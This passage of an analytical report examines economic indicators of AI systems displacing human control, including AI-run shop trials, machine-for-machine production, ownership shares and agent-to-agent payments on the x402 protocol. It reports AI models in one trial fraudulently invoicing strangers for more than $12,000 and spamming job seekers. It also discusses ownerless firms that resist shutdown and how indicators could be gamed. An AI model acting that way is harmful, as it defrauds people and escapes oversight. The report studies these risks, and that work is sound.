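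A founder could also create companies with no human owners by setting up two that own each other and then leaving both. Since 2021, Wyoming has let an LLC register as a decentralized autonomous organization, a company that can leave its management to an algorithm. But an entrepreneur who wants AI to run a business doesn't need these arrangements, because a human owner can let the AI decide. Companies with no human owners are therefore likely to remain a small part of any automated economy. They may matter mainly because no owner could be ordered to shut them down.

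### Trials of AI-run businesses

Several companies have tested whether AI can run a business in practice. In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs to have one of its Claude models manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs, which studies AI-run businesses, has since opened a shop and a café of its own. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* and Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describe shorter trials with less human involvement.

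| Trial | Length | What AI controlled | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase (2025) | About a month | Stock, prices, suppliers | Restocked the shop | Lost money |
| Project Vend, second phase (2025) | Several months | The same, with an AI chief executive | Added tools and redesigned the system | Became profitable |
| Andon Market, San Francisco (2026) | Open since April | Orders, prices, schedules, hiring | Signed the lease, employed the staff, reviewed a dismissal | $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by September |
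| Bottleneck Labs, seven models (2026) | 72 hours | A computer and $300 each | Voided invoices and disabled accounts | No revenue, nearly $3,200 lost |
| Make Me a Million-Bench, 15 businesses (2026) | 77 hours | Business idea, website, advertising, sales | Gave no help during the run | 12 sales, $2,742 lost |

In the first phase of Project Vend, the AI shopkeeper, Claudius, was good at finding suppliers. When an employee wanted a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly located two sellers of Dutch products. It was much worse at saying no. The Decoder reports that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value. For the second phase, Anthropic gave it better tools, including a system for keeping track of customers, and an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash. With these changes and newer models, the business became profitable and expanded to New York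 and London. People made none of the daily decisions about stock, but they made a major decision when they redesigned the management between phases.

Andon Market is a more realistic test because it has a street address, a three-year lease and human staff. It also shows how hard it can be to tell who makes the decisions. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson describes the company's businesses as having no human "decision-makers". *On Running a Real Business*, a post under the name of Luna, the AI manager, states that Luna makes most of its dozens of daily decisions without human input but consults "the Board" when its tools break or it is unsure about strategy.

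Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who wrote that Luna, the store's AI, still needs people to rubber-stamp any decision it makes. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he did not want to leave the shop floor unattended.

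In August 2026, the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) describes this as Luna's decision. According to Pandey's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (2026), Luna recommended the dismissal after repeated warnings, and humans reviewed it and carried it out. Stan reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written and needed a reminder.

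The shop's classification depends on which definition from the invented economy is used. It has employees, so a count of businesses without staff would miss it. Humans approved the dismissal, so it may not qualify as a firm without human approval. If that approval was a formality, the shop belongs with the companies where a person signs whatever the AI proposes. Official records could not settle the matter, because a payroll database would list the staff as employees of Andon Labs, which has human founders. This one small shop is hard to classify even though journalists have visited it repeatedly, and a statistical agency would have to classify millions of firms that nobody has visited.

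The staff also provided informal oversight that would not appear on an organization chart. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, the AI manager ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. It then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) adds that the baristas put the manager's stranger purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

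In Make Me a Million-Bench, Andon Labs removed this kind of help and gave three models (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon) five businesses each. Each business started on November 30 with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, and the ability to create more AI agents (Faisal, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, 2026). The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours.

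The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* that Claude made 11 of the 12 sales, worth $698. Claude's businesses, which included one selling funeral programs and one selling Santa-themed products, lost an average of $203. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing and spent very little, so it won with an average loss of $89. It had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data.

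A business with no employees pays no wages, so its value added is close to its profit. Together, the 15 businesses therefore reduced the output of firms without human decision-makers by roughly $2,742, while the companies that sold them advertising gained. Thousands of similar businesses could open without raising the indicator, so a count of them would rise much sooner than their share of GDP. However, the trial lasted only three days, and many businesses run by people lose money in their first year.

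Bottleneck Labs set fewer rules and told its seven models to make as much money as possible. One, Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, and it then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Another, Grok 4.5, collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers and sent them spam. Most of the models were asleep much of the time, one for more than 40 hours straight. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier trial in which a model took over a working phone app for 24 hours. The app gained five users and no revenue, and the company put the loss at $447.

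The fake invoices are more worrying than the losses, but they don't show a loss of control, because Bottleneck Labs noticed them, voided them and closed the accounts. Although its models had no human decision-maker for three days, they remained under human oversight because somebody was watching throughout and could turn them off.

Larger trials may follow. In September 2026, Andon Labs opened a waitlist for Pion, the platform that runs its businesses, so that other people could hand companies over to AI agents. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reports that the startup Skyfall AI plans to buy an existing company and give an AI real authority to try to double its revenue. That would test the more important route to an automated firm, in which AI takes over a business that already has customers and staff.

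### How large is the share now?

None of these official sources or trials gives an estimate of the current share. The Census Bureau does not ask who makes a firm's major decisions, and the trials are far too small to affect national accounts.

The survey gives a crude upper limit. A firm that uses no AI cannot be an automated firm, so if firms answered accurately, automated firms made up at most 18% of American employers and employed at most 32% of their workers at the turn of 2026. The true figures must be far lower, since most uses of AI have nothing to do with running a company. The lower limit is close to zero. Almost all of the uncertainty is about how many companies have directors who approve whatever the AI proposes, and neither limit helps to estimate that number.

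The Census Bureau could narrow the range by adding a few questions to its survey about who proposed a firm's largest investment in the past year, who approved it, and whether anyone had rejected or substantially changed an AI recommendation. It could then match the answers to each firm's revenue and payroll. Because firms may understate AI's role, the bureau would also need to interview a sample of them in more depth. For businesses without employees, payment companies and platforms like Pion probably have better records, because they can see which accounts are run by software.

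Companies could also manipulate the value added. A corporate group with an automated subsidiary and a conventional parent can shift profit between them by changing the prices they charge each other, as multinationals already do to reduce their taxes. If the subsidiary sold its products to the parent for less, the indicator would fall even though AI still made the same decisions.

Even an accurate figure would have low specificity, because it would include firms that people still control. An owner who lets AI run a chain of laundromats has not lost control of it if he reads the accounts each month and could replace the software within a week. The firm would be a much greater concern if he could no longer understand the accounts, or if nobody remained who knew how to run a laundromat. A survey about who makes a firm's decisions could therefore usefully include a question about how long the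 firm could keep operating if its AI systems were switched off.

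## Production by machines for machines

Christiano's story, in which automated factories mostly supply other automated factories, suggests an indicator based on the share of automated firms' sales that goes to other automated firms rather than to people. An automated bakery depends on people who can stop buying its bread, but an automated toolmaker that sells only to other automated firms does not depend on human customers in this way.

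Suppose an economy has two kinds of automated firm. Machine makers sell machines to one another and to food producers, which sell all their food to people. Prices stay the same.

| | Year 1 ($ million) | Year 10 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Machines sold to machine makers | 30 | 900 |
| Machines sold to food producers | 70 | 100 |
| Food sold to people | 400 | 500 |
| Total sales | 500 | 1,500 |
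| Share of all sales that goes to automated firms | 20% | 67% |
| Share of machine sales that goes to machine makers | 30% | 90% |

People buy 25% more food in year 10 than in year 1, so nobody has an obvious reason to complain. But if the food producers stopped buying in year 10, the machine makers would lose only 10% of their sales, compared with 70% in year 1. This is the loss of bargaining power that Critch and Krueger described, and the last row of the table shows it most directly.

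The share of all sales is easier to misread, because it depends on how many firms stand between a mine and a customer. Suppose an automated mine sells $30 million of ore to an automated smelter, which sells $60 million of metal to an automated bicycle factory, which sells $100 million of bicycles to people. Automated firms buy 47% of what these three companies sell, although all the ore ends up in bicycles for people. If the mine and the smelter merged, the figure would drop to 37.5% with no change in production. A group of automated firms could therefore make itself look harmless by buying its suppliers.

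One way to detect production by machines for machines is to follow each product to its final use. Economists trace products with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The tables group firms by industry, so an automated steelmaker appears in the same row as one run by people. The most detailed American tables also come out only about every five years. Tax records may be more useful. Belgium, for example, requires businesses to report their yearly sales to each business customer registered for value-added tax, so officials there can see who supplies whom. They would still need to know which firms were automated.

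### Why it would look like a boom

GDP leaves out intermediate goods, such as the metal in a bicycle, to avoid counting them twice. But when a firm buys a machine that lasts for years, national accounts treat the purchase as investment, which is part of final demand, alongside household and government consumption. This is true even if the firm will use the machine to build more machines.

In the two-sector economy, GDP therefore triples from $500 million to $1,500 million, growing about 13% a year, while food consumption grows about 2.5% a year. A finance minister who looked only at GDP would see record growth and miss how slowly food consumption was rising.

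Statisticians could separate investment in equipment for firms that sell to people from investment in equipment for firms that make more equipment. Total investment alone would raise many false alarms. China has invested around 40% of its GDP or more for most of the past two decades, much of it in heavy industry, and people made those decisions. Countries preparing for war also build factories that make equipment for other factories.

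### Growth without customers

Scott Alexander doubted that firms could keep trading without a human customer at the end of the chain. But in the model in Sahil Sharma's *Growth Without Us* (2026), a closed machine economy (one that makes everything it needs) keeps growing without human consumers. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) describes a similar economy in which the only demand left is firms' own demand for investment. Such growth would serve no purpose, but it could still happen because the firms that grew fastest would displace the rest.

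How fast the machines could multiply depends partly on engineering. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates the rate from American data on 398 industries. An industry's output can be used up by other industries, replace worn-out equipment, become new equipment, or be consumed by households. Binder sets household consumption to zero, assumes that robots and AI do all the work with otherwise unchanged technology, and calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries can expand together, known as the von Neumann growth rate. For example, suppose an economy has a single product, and $100 of machines produces $60 of new machines a year, net of repairs. If the new machines go straight to work, the stock doubles in about 14 months.

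Binder finds that with free labor and equipment used as it is today, the economy would grow at a rate of 61% a year and double in 1.1 years. The cost of robots and computers, more expensive mining and energy, and construction delays together lower the growth rate to 45%, for a doubling time of about a year and a half. If households also consume as much as is optimal in a standard economic model of saving, the rate falls to 23% and doubling takes three years.

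Human consumption thus substantially slows a machine economy's growth, and anyone who cuts it gains on their rivals. In one of Binder's examples, two equally large countries could each grow at 80% a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years the first is about twice as large. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder argues that competition makes such restraint in reinvestment unstable.

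The calculation also shows how a self-reproducing economy would appear in ordinary industrial statistics. Construction, machinery, metals, vehicles and electronics make up about 10% of American output today. At maximum growth they would make up about 62%, with machinery alone rising from 1.1% to 17.1%. Binder cautions against taking these shares literally, since prices would change as the economy did. Still, governments already publish machinery's share of output, and a large, sustained rise would be easy to notice.

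Commenters on *The AI Industrial Explosion* disagreed about who would buy an automated economy's output. One argued that every product exists because some human eventually wants it, so the economy cannot outgrow human demand while people stay in control. Another compared the machine economy to automated factories that someone builds on an alien planet, where it makes no difference whether the native animals want the output. A reply added that people could want practically unlimited production for an arms race or to remake the world according to an ideology. The first commenter thought these were special cases. But they are plausible enough to matter for the indicator, because a government that ordered ten million military robots would increase sales between automated firms while remaining fully in charge of them.

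### The human ownership share

People who buy little from the machine economy might still own it. A second result of Sharma's model is that, at maximal growth, the share of the economy that humans own falls at the rate at which they consume out of their wealth.

The arithmetic behind such a result is short. Let all wealth earn the same return, *g*. Owners who reinvest everything see their wealth grow at *g*. People spend a fraction *c* of their wealth each year, so theirs grows at *g* − *c*. If the human part is small enough that the whole economy still grows at about *g*, the human share *s* shrinks at the rate *c*:

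s(t) = s(0) × e^(−ct)

The share halves every ln 2 / *c* years, where *c* is the fraction of wealth spent each year. At 3%, about what a cautious retiree might spend, the half-life is 23 years. At 30%, it is 2.3 years. If capital returned 60% a year, as in Binder's fastest-growing economies, someone who spent 30% of their wealth each year would be spending only half of their income.

The human share falls just as quickly in a stagnant economy as in one that doubles every year, because the growth rate drops out of the formula. Growth does affect how people live in the meantime. With a 60% return and 3% spending, human wealth grows by 57% a year while the human share declines. With a 2% return and the same spending, people also get poorer. The ownership share alone therefore doesn't show whether the loss is relative or absolute, a distinction drawn by Kulveit and colleagues.

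The formula works less well at the start, when people own nearly everything. Their spending then slows the whole economy, not just their own part of it, and the ratio of human to nonhuman wealth falls at the rate *c*. Starting from 99%, the human share would take 153 years to fall to one-half at 3% spending, and 15 years at 30%. A monitor who applied the simple half-life to today's economy would expect the change far too soon.

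A more basic assumption is that something other than people owns the rest. When a company reinvests its profits, the gains legally belong to its shareholders, and nearly all shares ultimately belong to people, governments or charities. If every owner is human, the human share stays at 100% however much people spend. Wealth only moves from those who spend more to those who spend less, as in Christiano's example of the owner who reinvests 95%. For the human share to decline, there must be something like the ownerless companies that Bayern described.

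Taxes would also change the result. If a government taxed nonhuman wealth at 1% a year and gave the money to people, who spent 3% of their wealth a year, the human share would stop falling at one-third, the tax rate divided by the spending rate. But this remedy works only while people still control the government.

Even a high ownership share is weak evidence of control. Shareholders can own all of an automated firm and still have no practical way to replace the software that runs it. The share is probably most useful as a late warning. If national balance sheets showed a growing amount of wealth that no human, government or charity ultimately owned, both the law and the economy would have gone badly wrong.

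### Can one part of the economy grow alone?

Binder's calculation assumes full automation. Whether machines could mostly supply other machines well before that point depends on how much the automated part of the economy relies on the rest.

*The economy is a graph, not a pipeline* (2026), a LessWrong post by a manufacturing engineer, describes the economy as a network of processes, part of which can grow by itself if it needs few inputs from the rest. An automated core of mines and factories could make most of its own equipment and trade for the few things it couldn't, such as computer chips and rare earths. It could grow this way even if hospitals still employed doctors. The post therefore objects to a common rule of thumb that automating a fraction *X* of the economy can multiply output by at most 1/(1 − *X*), so automating half of it can at most double GDP. The rule assumes that every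 sector has to grow in step, but when industry expanded tenfold in the industrial revolution, it did not need ten times as much corn or litigation.

A commenter answered that almost everything in the network is within three steps of steel, concrete or copper wire. To separate, the core would have to produce nearly all such staples about as cheaply as the rest of the world, so it would need to be as large as a big country's economy. The author agreed that the core would be very big but argued that it would be far smaller than today's manufacturing sector, which mostly makes consumer goods. The author also accepted that the rule of thumb would hold at first and fail only once enough supply chains had closed.

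Whether machines can make other machines without people depends largely on engineering details. In January 2026, the author thought that language models could not yet design machinery, and that making wiring harnesses still required people because robots handle flexible parts badly. Manufacturers can often avoid flexible parts by redesigning the product, and some electric cars already use rigid metal conductors in place of wires.

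The opposing bottleneck argument holds that the tasks people still do will limit everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks "weak links". In their model, what matters is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of GDP, output would be multiplied by

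(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Elasticity σ | Software automated (2% of GDP) | All cognitive work automated (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.7% | +14% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula reduces to the rule of thumb that the LessWrong post criticizes. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. At that value, machines that were infinitely productive at all cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

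In their simulations of the future, if machines improve throughout the economy as they have in American business since 1950, average income in 2060 is only 13% above its current trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In the slower scenario, the economy's path looks the same for 75 years whether every task is eventually automated or 3% of tasks never are. GDP growth would therefore give almost no warning of which outcome was coming.

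Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, replies to the bottleneck view by separating work that is essential for growth from work that is not. He finds that as computing power expands, the economy automates all the essential work. People may keep doing some of the rest, but labor's share of GDP approaches zero. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* counters that even a very mild preference for things done by humans could keep labor's share high, because machine-made goods become so plentiful that people stop valuing more of them.

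These positions conflict less than they seem to. Jones and Tonetti study how much a whole economy gains when part of it improves, and that gain can stay small if many people still work as nurses and electricians. The LessWrong post is about whether the improving part can operate without those workers. It can probably do without the nurses. As long as it needs the electricians, people keep some leverage over it, so a list of the human tasks that automated firms still have to buy would be a valuable supplement to their sales figures. People would lose that leverage once automated firms no longer needed the last essential task, perhaps quite suddenly. Labor's share of income would be a poor substitute for the list, because people could earn most of the income in an economy by performing music for one another while the automated firms needed none of them.

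### What economists can measure now

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), a Bank of Canada working paper, treats American AI as if it were an island trading with the human economy. The island imports electricity and labor, exports AI services, and keeps the models it trains. Its GDP is what it produces minus what it imports.

To estimate this, Korinek and McKelvey start from the electricity that AI data centers use, convert it into hours of work by each type of chip, and multiply those hours by each chip's rental price. This gives $219 billion of computing in 2025. They assume that half of it trains models and half runs them for users, and that AI companies sell the second half for 1.5 times its cost.

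| Part of AI GDP in 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Training and research, kept on the island | 109.6 |
| AI services sold | 164.4 |
| Minus data-center labor | 0.4 |
| Minus electricity | 11.9 |
| Minus labor for AI services | 11.0 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

AI GDP was $42 billion in 2023 and $102 billion in 2024, and has grown by about 145% a year. In 2025 it equaled roughly 0.8% of American GDP. Ordinary national accounts show much less of this activity, because businesses buy most AI services as intermediate goods.

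In the table, 40% of AI's production goes to making more AI. This share resembles this section's indicator, but it follows entirely from the two assumptions. If half of all computing goes to training and the other half carries a markup of 1.5, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.75), or 40%, in all three years. The calculated share would not rise even if companies moved most of their chips to training. AI companies know how they divide their computing, and Korinek and McKelvey ask for better data on it.

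The island also imports all its chips and buildings, which people and ordinary companies make. A closed machine economy would have to make these itself, so the share of its own equipment that the island produces may be a better indicator than its GDP. Every sale of AI services counts as an export to the human economy, so the island's accounts would not distinguish sales to automated firms from sales to people.

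Korinek and McKelvey find that AI GDP, adjusted for quality, grew by about 2,600% a year. This figure depends on the estimate of how quickly AI is getting cheaper. They track the lowest price of any model that reaches a given level of performance and find that, after allowing for longer answers, this price falls by 94% a year.

*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a draft for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference, reports a much slower decline. It fits a trend to 19 launch prices of leading models from March 2023 to March 2026. Prices fell by 24.5% a year, or by 38.5% after adjusting for capability (95% confidence interval 14% to 56%). The adjustment divides each price by the model's score on an index of test results, so a model that scores 150 counts as only 15% more AI than one that scores 130, however much more it can do.

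AI that cost $100 at the start of a year would cost $6 at the end by one estimate and $61.50 by the other. With the slower price decline, the quantity of AI services sold in 2025 would have grown about fourfold instead of 39-fold. An alarm based on "real" AI output therefore depends largely on the choice of price index.

Bontadini and colleagues propose two quantities for tracking how AI spreads. One is the rate of change of AI's rental price, which is what a firm pays to use a given amount of AI for a period. It should be a leading indicator, since cheaper AI gives firms a reason to adopt more of it, and it is easy to observe because AI companies publish their prices. A company can distort it by selling cheaply to win customers, and Bontadini and colleagues exclude one model by the Chinese company DeepSeek from their trend for this reason.

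Another indicator is the share of income that goes to the owners of AI capital, meaning software, data and computing equipment. National accounts do not report AI separately, so the estimate covers digital capital in general. Digital capital's share of American business income has risen sharply since 2017, mostly within the industries that produce software.

Part of that concentration comes from the way statisticians record cloud services. A trucking company might pay $40 million in wages and $10 million to rent AI. If it owned the AI, the accounts would show $10 million of capital income in trucking. Because it rents, they show an intermediate purchase, and the income appears at the AI company. The national total is about the same either way, but trucking looks much less automated than it is. When Bontadini and colleagues add cloud payments back to the industries that make them, digital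 capital's share outside the software industry rises noticeably, though they could not separate AI from other cloud services.

A low income share would not be reassuring, because AI could run most of an economy and still earn little of its income. Using data from 12 countries between 1998 and 2019, Bontadini and colleagues estimate that firms replace other inputs with cheaper technology only to a limited extent. In their simulation, the price of information technology falls by 10% a year, its share of income drops to zero within 30 years, and labor's share rises. Similarly, farming became so productive that it is now a tiny part of rich economies, even though people there would starve without it. Bontadini and colleagues add that AI may change how firms combine tasks, which could reverse their result.

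Neither paper measures human control of AI, and neither paper's methods could detect its loss. Suppose two insurers each spend $10 million a year on the same AI to decide claims. One has staff who review a sample of the decisions and can switch the system off, while the other has dismissed everyone who understood it. Both add the same amount to AI GDP and to the income of AI's owners. The difference would appear only in the wages of the first insurer's reviewers, a tiny part of labor's share of income. Fortune (2026) reports that this share has fallen to its lowest recorded level in the United States while corporate profit margins keep reaching new highs. This is evidence that owners are gaining relative to workers, but it doesn't show whether either group could still stop the machines.

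## The fraction of transactions between AI agents

The companies in Critch's production web win business partly because they close deals without waiting for anyone. One way to look for this is to count agent-to-agent transactions, which are payments or contracts in which AI agents act for both sides and no person approves the individual deal. These can be measured as a fraction of the number of all transactions or of their total value.

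Suppose a small economy has 10,000 transactions a day.

| | Number | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI agent buys data from another | 9,000 | $0.01 | $90 |
| People shop | 990 | $50 | $49,500 |
| Companies pay suppliers after a manager approves | 10 | $5,000 | $50,000 |

Agent-to-agent transactions make up 90% of the total by count and less than 0.1% by value. If the agent that sells data starts charging once a day instead of once per query, and AI agents take over both sides of the ten supplier payments, the fraction by count drops to about 1% and the fraction by value rises to 50%. Anyone who tracked only the count would wrongly conclude that agents had almost stopped dealing with one another.

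The fraction by value also depends on which transactions the total includes. Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers, moves more than $4 trillion on a typical day, mostly between financial institutions. Any purchases by AI agents would look negligible beside that amount. A better measure of who runs the ordinary economy would count only purchases of goods and services, with financial trading tracked separately.

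### What payment records leave out

To classify a transaction, an analyst would need to know whether a person or an AI agent made the decision on each side, whom each agent was working for, whether anyone approved this particular deal, and whether the two sides have different owners. A normal card record contains the card, the merchant, the amount and the time. If an agent types its owner's card number into a checkout page, the record looks the same as if the owner had typed it. According to *Agent payments stack*, a page by the venture capital firm a16z, merchants have no consistent way to tell whether a customer is an agent or a person, or what limits an agent's owner has set.

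Approval is the hardest of these facts to recover because it usually happens outside the payment system, in an email, a chat window or a conversation. It also varies in scope, since an owner might approve one purchase, a monthly budget, or a rule such as reordering coffee when fewer than ten bags are left. Purchases under a budget or a rule count as agent-to-agent transactions if an agent also acts for the seller, because nobody approves the individual deal. A lack of individual approval isn't alarming in itself, since households have paid electricity bills by direct debit for decades.

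Contracts negotiated between AI agents can be even harder to detect. For several years, Walmart has used a chatbot to negotiate with some of its suppliers. If a supplier also used a chatbot, AI would have settled the terms on both sides, but the bank would see only a company paying an invoice.

Registration is an unreliable guide to which transactions involve AI agents. Since January 2026, a standard for blockchains (public ledgers that many computers maintain together) has let anyone register an AI agent, along with a file that describes its services. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file and at least one working service. Most of the rest were placeholders. A payment from a registered address could therefore come from a person,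 and a busy agent might never register.

### How an x402 payment works

Most payment records are private, but anyone can read a blockchain, and this has made x402 the best-documented case of software paying software. x402 is a set of rules for making payments over the web, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a status code that the web's engineers set aside in the 1990s and that hardly anyone used. A payment takes five steps:

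1. An agent asks a server for something, such as a company's sales figures.
2. The server replies with the code 402, a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorization for that amount, usually in USDC, a digital token designed to be worth one dollar.
4. A company known as a facilitator submits the authorization to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.
5. The tokens move to the seller, and the server sends the figures.

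No person has to take part. Unlike cards, the system suits very small purchases. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard American rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents for online card payments, so the fee on a one-cent purchase would be about 30 times the price. Most buyers want tools for developers, according to Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*. One seller charges a cent to extract data from a web page, another rents out browser sessions, and a third sells contact details to the AI agents of sales teams.

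The blockchain records who paid whom, how much and when, but not whether an AI agent, a simple script or a person signed the authorization, or whether the seller delivered anything. The ledger alone is therefore not enough to confirm that the buyer or the seller in an x402 payment is an AI agent, although these payments are often described as payments by AI agents.

### Tracing 136.7 million payments

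The most thorough study of these payments is *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou et al., 2026). It covers Base, a low-cost blockchain that Coinbase launched, over the 280 days from September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026.

Ling and colleagues first had to find the payments, because nothing on the blockchain marks a transfer as x402. When somebody uses a signed authorization, the USDC software records a particular entry in the ledger, but other applications use such authorizations too. Transfers with this entry total $772 million. All USDC transfers from the addresses that submit authorizations total $42 billion, because those addresses also handle large transfers unrelated to x402. Ling and colleagues counted a payment only if it had the right entry and came through one of 30 known facilitators. This left 136,708,672 payments worth $44.1 million, about a thousandth of the $42 billion.

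Ling and colleagues next had to work out who was paying whom. They identified the payer from the signature, because the address that submits a payment belongs to the facilitator. One person can open thousands of wallets at almost no cost, so they then looked for wallets that had the same owner. They linked wallets first funded by the same unusual source, often in identical amounts, and wallets whose addresses shared an ending too unlikely to be a coincidence. They did not count a shared exchange as a link, because exchanges fund the wallets of many unrelated customers.

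The usual signs of fake trading are little help here. Investigators of other markets look for bots, regular intervals and identical tiny amounts, but a genuine AI agent that buys data at a fixed price behaves in just this way. Ling and colleagues relied instead on whether money reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets. They sorted the payments into three classes:

| Class | What the ledger shows | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
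|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or money circulates in a group and none leaves | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% |
| Internal | One linked wallet pays another, but some money leaves the group | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside any group linked to the payer | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% |

Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025. All three stopped within two seconds of each other. In the largest internal group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single hub, which sent 98% of the money back to the account that had funded the wallets. This cost that account $6,917, or one dollar for every 4,500 payments.

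Internal payments are not necessarily fraudulent. A platform that manages wallets for its customers could produce the same pattern while serving real demand, and Ling and colleagues make no claim about anyone's intentions. They argue that such payments, like a payment processor's internal bookkeeping, do not show independent parties trading. When they gave the benefit of the doubt to every group with no evidence against it besides shared funding, fictitious and internal payments together fell from 85% of the count to 72%.

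The ledger gives only a range for how much of the activity was genuine. The upper bound is $20.3 million, which includes everything not provably fictitious, or $12.8 million without the internal payments. The lower bound is $187,861, the portion of the unattributed money that went to services listed by name in Coinbase's catalog of x402 sellers. The true amount could be well above this minimum, because many sellers may never have joined the catalog. But the catalog does not suggest a thriving market. The 25,163 services it advertised on Base belonged to 811 recipients, and only 249 of those had ever earned at least $10.

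Ling and colleagues also tried to estimate how many of the unattributed payers were genuine. Seven people judged a sample of 500 payers by their behavior, and models trained on those judgments flagged 88% of the remaining payers as likely artificial. This figure deserves less weight than the others because people who expect fake traffic to look mechanical will probably misjudge real AI agents as fake, and the models would learn the same mistake.

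### Does this look like a machine economy?

The firms in the production web buy from one another as well as sell, but Ling and colleagues found that the x402 network consists mostly of separate stars, each with many wallets paying one hub. Recipients rarely pay their payers back, and the hubs hardly share any customers. This pattern shows that chains of automated suppliers on Base were not yet doing much of their business through x402. It isn't evidence of fraud, because an ordinary shop with many customers has the same pattern of payments.

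If such chains did appear, the method could misclassify them as fake trade. If a single investor had funded both companies in Scott Alexander's loop of steel and mining robots, and no money ever left the pair, Ling and colleagues' rules would label their trade fictitious. A self-contained machine economy can look the same as fraud in a payment ledger, so somebody would have to check whether the steel and the robots exist.

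The timing of payments might give a better clue. For each frequent payer, Ling and colleagues measured how strongly activity varied over the day, with zero meaning a constant rate around the clock. The median was 0.79 for customers of advertised services, 0.12 for the internal groups and 0.08 for the fictitious payers. The customers' activity apparently follows human sleeping hours, either their own or those of the people they work for. If this rhythm faded among genuine customers, more of the buying would be happening on the agents' own schedule. However, people who leave their agents working overnight would cause the same change without losing any control, and a script could easily imitate office hours.

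### What a rewarded count measures

Goodhart's law explains much of the gap between the number of payments and the trade behind them. Public websites rank x402 services by completed payments, and the backers of some crypto tokens cite payment counts as a sign of success, so both service operators and token backers can benefit from a high count. Producing one costs very little, because the facilitator pays the network fee and the operator gets the money back.

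Ling and colleagues estimated that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $355,583 in network fees. A second estimate, based on fees from different months and facilitators, came to $142,996. These estimates put the fee per payment at about a quarter and a tenth of a cent, respectively, and the operators who inflated the count mostly did not pay even that.

The history of the payments fits this explanation. From October to December 2025, active payers fell from 175,234 to 46,791, while the average number of payments per payer rose from 23 to 920. On January 1, 2026, Coinbase, which had relayed 64% of the payments, began charging a fee per payment, and the number of daily payments dropped by almost 700,000. Some of the largest groups were winding down in the same weeks, so the fee may not have been the only cause. A new version of x402, which real customers might have noticed,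 had no visible effect.

Replacing the transaction count with another statistic that is easy to inflate would not help for long. If websites ranked services by their number of customers, operators would open more wallets to appear to have more customers. Money that an independent seller receives and keeps is harder to fake because somebody has to give it up, though the seller could still return it through a bank account that no blockchain shows.

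### The same protocol, counted four ways

Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base, worth $639,049, in the 30 days to early August 2026. They started from a list of 21 facilitators and matched each authorization to a transfer of the same amount between the same addresses. This method resembles Ling and colleagues' identification step, but Jin and colleagues did not look for linked wallets. They describe an active market with five sellers for every buyer, which is an odd ratio for a market. Ling and colleagues found four times as many payers as recipients over their longer period.

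One pair of wallets might explain much of this activity. Ling and colleagues found that on June 9, 2026, one payer began sending one recipient enough payments to raise the daily count by about 395,000. Jin and colleagues' average for all of Base was 388,000 a day. If the pair was still active in July, it could account for most of their total, but neither study shows whether it was.

*Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which was later updated with data up to September 1, 2026, reports a much smaller count of 432,913 payments worth $130,171. The count includes only x402 payments routed through one contract on Base. It misses every payment that a facilitator sent directly to the USDC contract, so the paper presents its figures as a minimum.

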